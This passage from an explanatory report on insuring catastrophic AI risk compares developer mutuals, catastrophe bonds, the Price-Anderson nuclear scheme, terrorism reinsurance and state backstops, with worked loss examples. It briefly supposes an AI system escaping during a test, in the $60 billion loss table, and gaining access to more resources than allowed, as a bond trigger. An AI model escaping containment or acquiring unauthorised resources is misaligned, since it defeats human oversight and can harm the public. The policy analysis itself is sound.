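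The members would also have a reason to watch one another, because each would pay $400 million of any $2 billion loss. But a developer that caused an accident would pay only that share plus its retention, so if the inspectors did their job poorly, the mutual would weaken the developer's incentive to be careful.

#### Shared failure

The saving disappears if one flaw affects every member. If all five developers copy the same faulty safety technique and each loses $2 billion, the mutual owes $10 billion. Each member's share is then $2 billion, the same as its own loss, so the mutual hasn't spread the risk.

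The ability of the mutual's members to pay is also correlated. One terrible accident could frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry, just when the mutual needed more money from them. Trout and colleagues note that several economic institutions already see the AI investment boom as a risk to global growth. Reinsurance or reserves in safe assets would help much more than a promise from members to pay later, because neither depends much on the price of AI shares.

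#### Too few members

If one of five developers leaves, the mutual loses a fifth of its premiums. A large member could therefore threaten to leave unless the inspectors became more lenient. A law requiring cover and barring captives would weaken this threat, because the developer would have to find another insurer.

An inspector from one of the five companies might also ignore a weakness at another, expecting the same treatment in return. This is less tempting when each company would have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for the other's accident, but executives may discount a payment that seems unlikely during their time in charge.

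#### Collusion

The mutual's members are competitors. A rule requiring three months of testing before any release might prevent a disaster, but it might also protect the leading developer from a rival about to overtake it. Inspectors could also learn trade secrets, and developers might hide the information that matters most.

If the law required cover and only a mutual sold it, the mutual's members could also keep a new developer out of the market by refusing to insure it. To prevent this, the government could require the mutual to accept any developer that met published standards, and could appoint directors who work for none of the members. A joint underwriting association wouldn't have the same motive to exclude newcomers, because insurers would own it, but insurers know less about AI than developers do.

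If courts judged negligence by common practice, the members might also agree to keep safety standards low, as a monopoly insurer might.

### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposed that frontier developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. Investors put $100 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee called a coupon. If the defined disaster happens, the company releases the money to pay for the harm. Otherwise, the investors get their $100 million back when the bond ends. Victims don't have to rely on an insurer's ability to pay, because the money is already set aside.

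The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want four to six times that amount on top because they understand the risk poorly, so the coupon would be 10–14%. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support $350–500 million of bonds. That is more than OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks, but it would cover less than 1% of a $60 billion loss. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

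#### When investors would pay

A bond needs a trigger, a rule that decides when investors lose their money. The proposal discusses three:

- A court awards damages against the developer. This is accurate, but victims might wait years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more resources than a set amount. Payment is quick, but the event might happen without harming anyone, or people might suffer harm without it.
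- AI losses across the whole industry exceed a set amount. Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault, but a careful developer's investors could lose their money because of a careless rival.

The triggers could also work together. A technical failure might move the money into escrow, where it would stay until a court decided who was liable.

The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already own hurricane bonds. They like these bonds partly because a storm in Florida seldom affects the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors could lose money on the bond and on their technology shares at the same time. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

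#### What the price would show

The coupon would include a surcharge linked to a public safety score, so riskier developers would pay more. Independent assessors would calculate the score from tests and audits. On a $100 million bond, though, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is only $4 million a year, which a developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice. The score itself might matter more if customers and regulators took it into account.

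The coupon wouldn't reveal the probability of a disaster either. A 12% coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want 10% on top of that, or that they expect to lose 4% and want 8% on top.

Investors also know far less than developers about the risks. A developer that has just discovered a dangerous flaw could sell a bond before telling anyone. Investors would anticipate this and demand higher returns from every developer, which would discourage careful developers from selling bonds. Trout and colleagues also object that someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the developer, so bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. They add that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

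According to the proposal, weak demand for the bond might show that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy the bond because they couldn't understand it.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a nuclear loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who compensates the public after a nuclear accident in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, updated in July 2025, gives the current figures.

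Private insurers pay first, up to $500 million for each site. Above that, operators contribute up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, which makes a second layer of about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the same figures. Operators owe the second layer only after an accident, and American Nuclear Insurers administers the payments. If the money still isn't enough, operators can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $16 billion.

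Suppose an accident costs $5 billion. The insurers pay $500 million, and the operators pay the rest, about $47 million per reactor. The operator at fault pays the same amount per reactor as the others, so this second layer gives it little extra reason to be careful, though it gives the others a reason to watch it. The risk of losing an expensive reactor probably matters more to an operator than its share of the second layer.

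Accounts of the government's role differ. Trout and colleagues say that it covers a third layer, while CSIS says that it backs the other two. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the regulator protects operators against damages above their liability limit. The NRC itself, however, describes a cap on liability, after which Congress must decide whether victims need more help. The law is best read as protecting operators above the cap without guaranteeing victims any particular sum. After an accident costing $100 billion, most of the compensation would depend on a later vote in Congress.

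The scheme has never faced such a test. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

Nuclear cover is also cheap relative to its limit. In 2025, sites with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million limit, whereas Trout expects insurers to charge a frontier developer 6–10% of its limit.

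#### Making rivals share the bill

Weil suggests in AI Frontiers that AI developers could share catastrophic losses in a similar way, an arrangement called shared residual liability. The developer at fault would pay what it could, and its rivals would owe the rest. If a developer with $10 billion in assets caused $30 billion of harm, four rivals would cover the remaining $20 billion by paying $5 billion each.

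Victims would get $30 billion instead of $10 billion, but the developer at fault would lose $10 billion either way, so its incentive wouldn't change. The scheme would make AI safer only if rivals could restrain a careless competitor. Nuclear operators can, because they inspect one another's plants. If the law made AI developers pay for one another without giving them a right to inspect, a careful developer would bear a risk it couldn't control.

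### Terrorism insurance and weaker care

When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after September 2001, some construction projects halted because lenders required that cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under its 2019 renewal, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government pays part of their claims after a large attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Each insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and total payouts can't exceed $100 billion a year.

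Suppose an insurer has collected $1 billion in premiums and an attack causes $1.2 billion of claims. The insurer pays $400 million, which is the first $200 million plus a fifth of the other $1 billion. If better security had reduced the claims by $100 million, the insurer would have saved only $20 million, so it has much less reason to demand that security. The government can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on business policies, but careful customers pay the surcharge too.

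Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. They cite one study and don't say how large the effect was. The programme also brought insurers back into the market, and a fair judgment would weigh this benefit against the loss of care. The loss of care could matter more for AI, because an AI developer decides what to build, how to test it and when to release it, while the owner of an office tower can hire guards but can't stop terrorists from planning an attack.

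The existing programme wouldn't help with most AI accidents. According to CSIS, it can cover a cyberattack that the government certifies as terrorism. A faulty model update wouldn't qualify, however much it cost.

CSIS is inconsistent about which existing scheme a government backstop for AI should follow. It calls for one like the terrorism backstop in one of its key judgments, but in its executive summary and final recommendations it favours the nuclear model, in which operators bear large losses before the government does. The nuclear model is better supported, since it keeps developers' money at risk.

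### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

CSIS gives several reasons for doubt. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known locations and regulated by one agency. An accident happens in one place, so it is fairly easy to decide whether the scheme applies. AI models, by contrast, are part of millions of business processes run by tens of thousands of organisations. One faulty model could harm thousands of organisations in different industries that share no regulator.

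Suppose a flaw in an AI model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each, and a government backstop applies to any single event that causes more than $2 billion in losses. If the flaw counts as one event, the loss is $10 billion and the government pays most of it. If it counts as 10,000 events, the government pays nothing. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the loss must be and which official decides.

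The comparison works better if the scheme covers only frontier developers, who are few and well known. The law could also let victims sue only the developer, as it does with nuclear operators. Trout favours this because insurers could then put all their capacity behind one company. But victims then couldn't sue a bank that let a model move money without checks. To keep the bank careful, the law could let the developer recover some of its costs from the bank.

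It may still be hard to prove what caused the harm. In a short essay on nuclear liability, Reddy points out that the path from a reactor failure to an injury is usually clear, whereas an AI system's answer might contribute to a biological attack only after several other steps. He suggests that developers disclose more and that the law presume causation in some cases. He also notes that reactor designs changed slowly enough for insurers to study them, but AI models change too quickly for that.

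### The state as insurer of last resort

In his 2024 paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the government insure developers against risks too large for private insurers. Cover would be compulsory, and each developer would pay a fee based on the risk it created.

The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, experts do best by saying what they believe. The fees would help pay for safety research.

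Suppose the experts think a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Its fee would be $1 billion a year. If the developer halved that chance, it would save $500 million a year. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, so the fee could discourage it from risking even human extinction, after which nobody could collect damages.

The obvious weakness is that the fee depends on the experts' estimate. If they had said 1 in 100,000, the fee would be only $100 million. A scoring method can reward honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Developers would also have billions of dollars at stake in the survey and might coordinate their answers. Trout himself wrote in 2025 that tools of this kind, such as prediction markets, need considerable work before governments can rely on them.

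A flat fee would be easier to collect, but it wouldn't reward care. American oil companies pay a fixed tax per barrel into a fund for oil spills, whether or not their ships are safe. Trout expects funds like this to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

CSIS would prepare a backstop now but introduce it only after a national database had shown what AI accidents cost. It says the backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay out. That is true of the government's budget, but a guarantee can make developers less careful even in years when nobody uses it.

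Governments may want a backstop for reasons other than safety. In March 2026 China announced a national reserve system to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, mainly so that companies would adopt them faster.

### A $60 billion loss

The table shows how the layers of a hypothetical insurance tower would share the cost if an AI system escaped during a test and caused $60 billion of damage. All the figures are invented, and the example assumes that five developers of equal size own the mutual.

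| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | The developer at fault | $1 billion |
| Next $4 billion | The mutual | $4 billion |
| Next $0.5 billion | Investors in catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion |
| Next $20 billion | All five developers equally | $20 billion |
| The rest | The government | $34.5 billion |

The developer at fault pays $5.8 billion, including its share of the mutual's loss, and its four rivals pay $4.8 billion each. If the accident frightened investors so badly that two of the rivals couldn't pay their $4 billion assessments, the government would have to find another $8 billion or leave some victims unpaid.

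The mutual's engineers would do most of the inspecting, but the government could help them. It runs classified tests of what models can do with weapons and cyberattacks, and Trout and colleagues suggest that it share summary scores with insurers.

Now suppose the accident has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and stronger isolation during tests would halve that chance for $30 million a year. The precaution would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year, so society would gain from it. The savings would go to different people:

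| Who saves | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| The developer | $5.8 million |
| Its four rivals | $19.2 million |
| Bond investors | $0.5 million |
| The government | $34.5 million |

The developer wouldn't pay $30 million to save $5.8 million. The mutual wouldn't require the precaution either, because its five members together would save only $25 million. A free backstop would therefore leave a worthwhile precaution undone, even with a well-run mutual below it.

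If the government charged the developer the full expected cost of its layer, the fee would be $69 million a year without the precaution and $34.5 million with it. The developer would then save $40.3 million and take the precaution. The government's inspectors needn't be perfect, but for the developer to take the precaution, the fee would have to fall by at least $24.2 million, about 70% of the true reduction in the government's expected cost.
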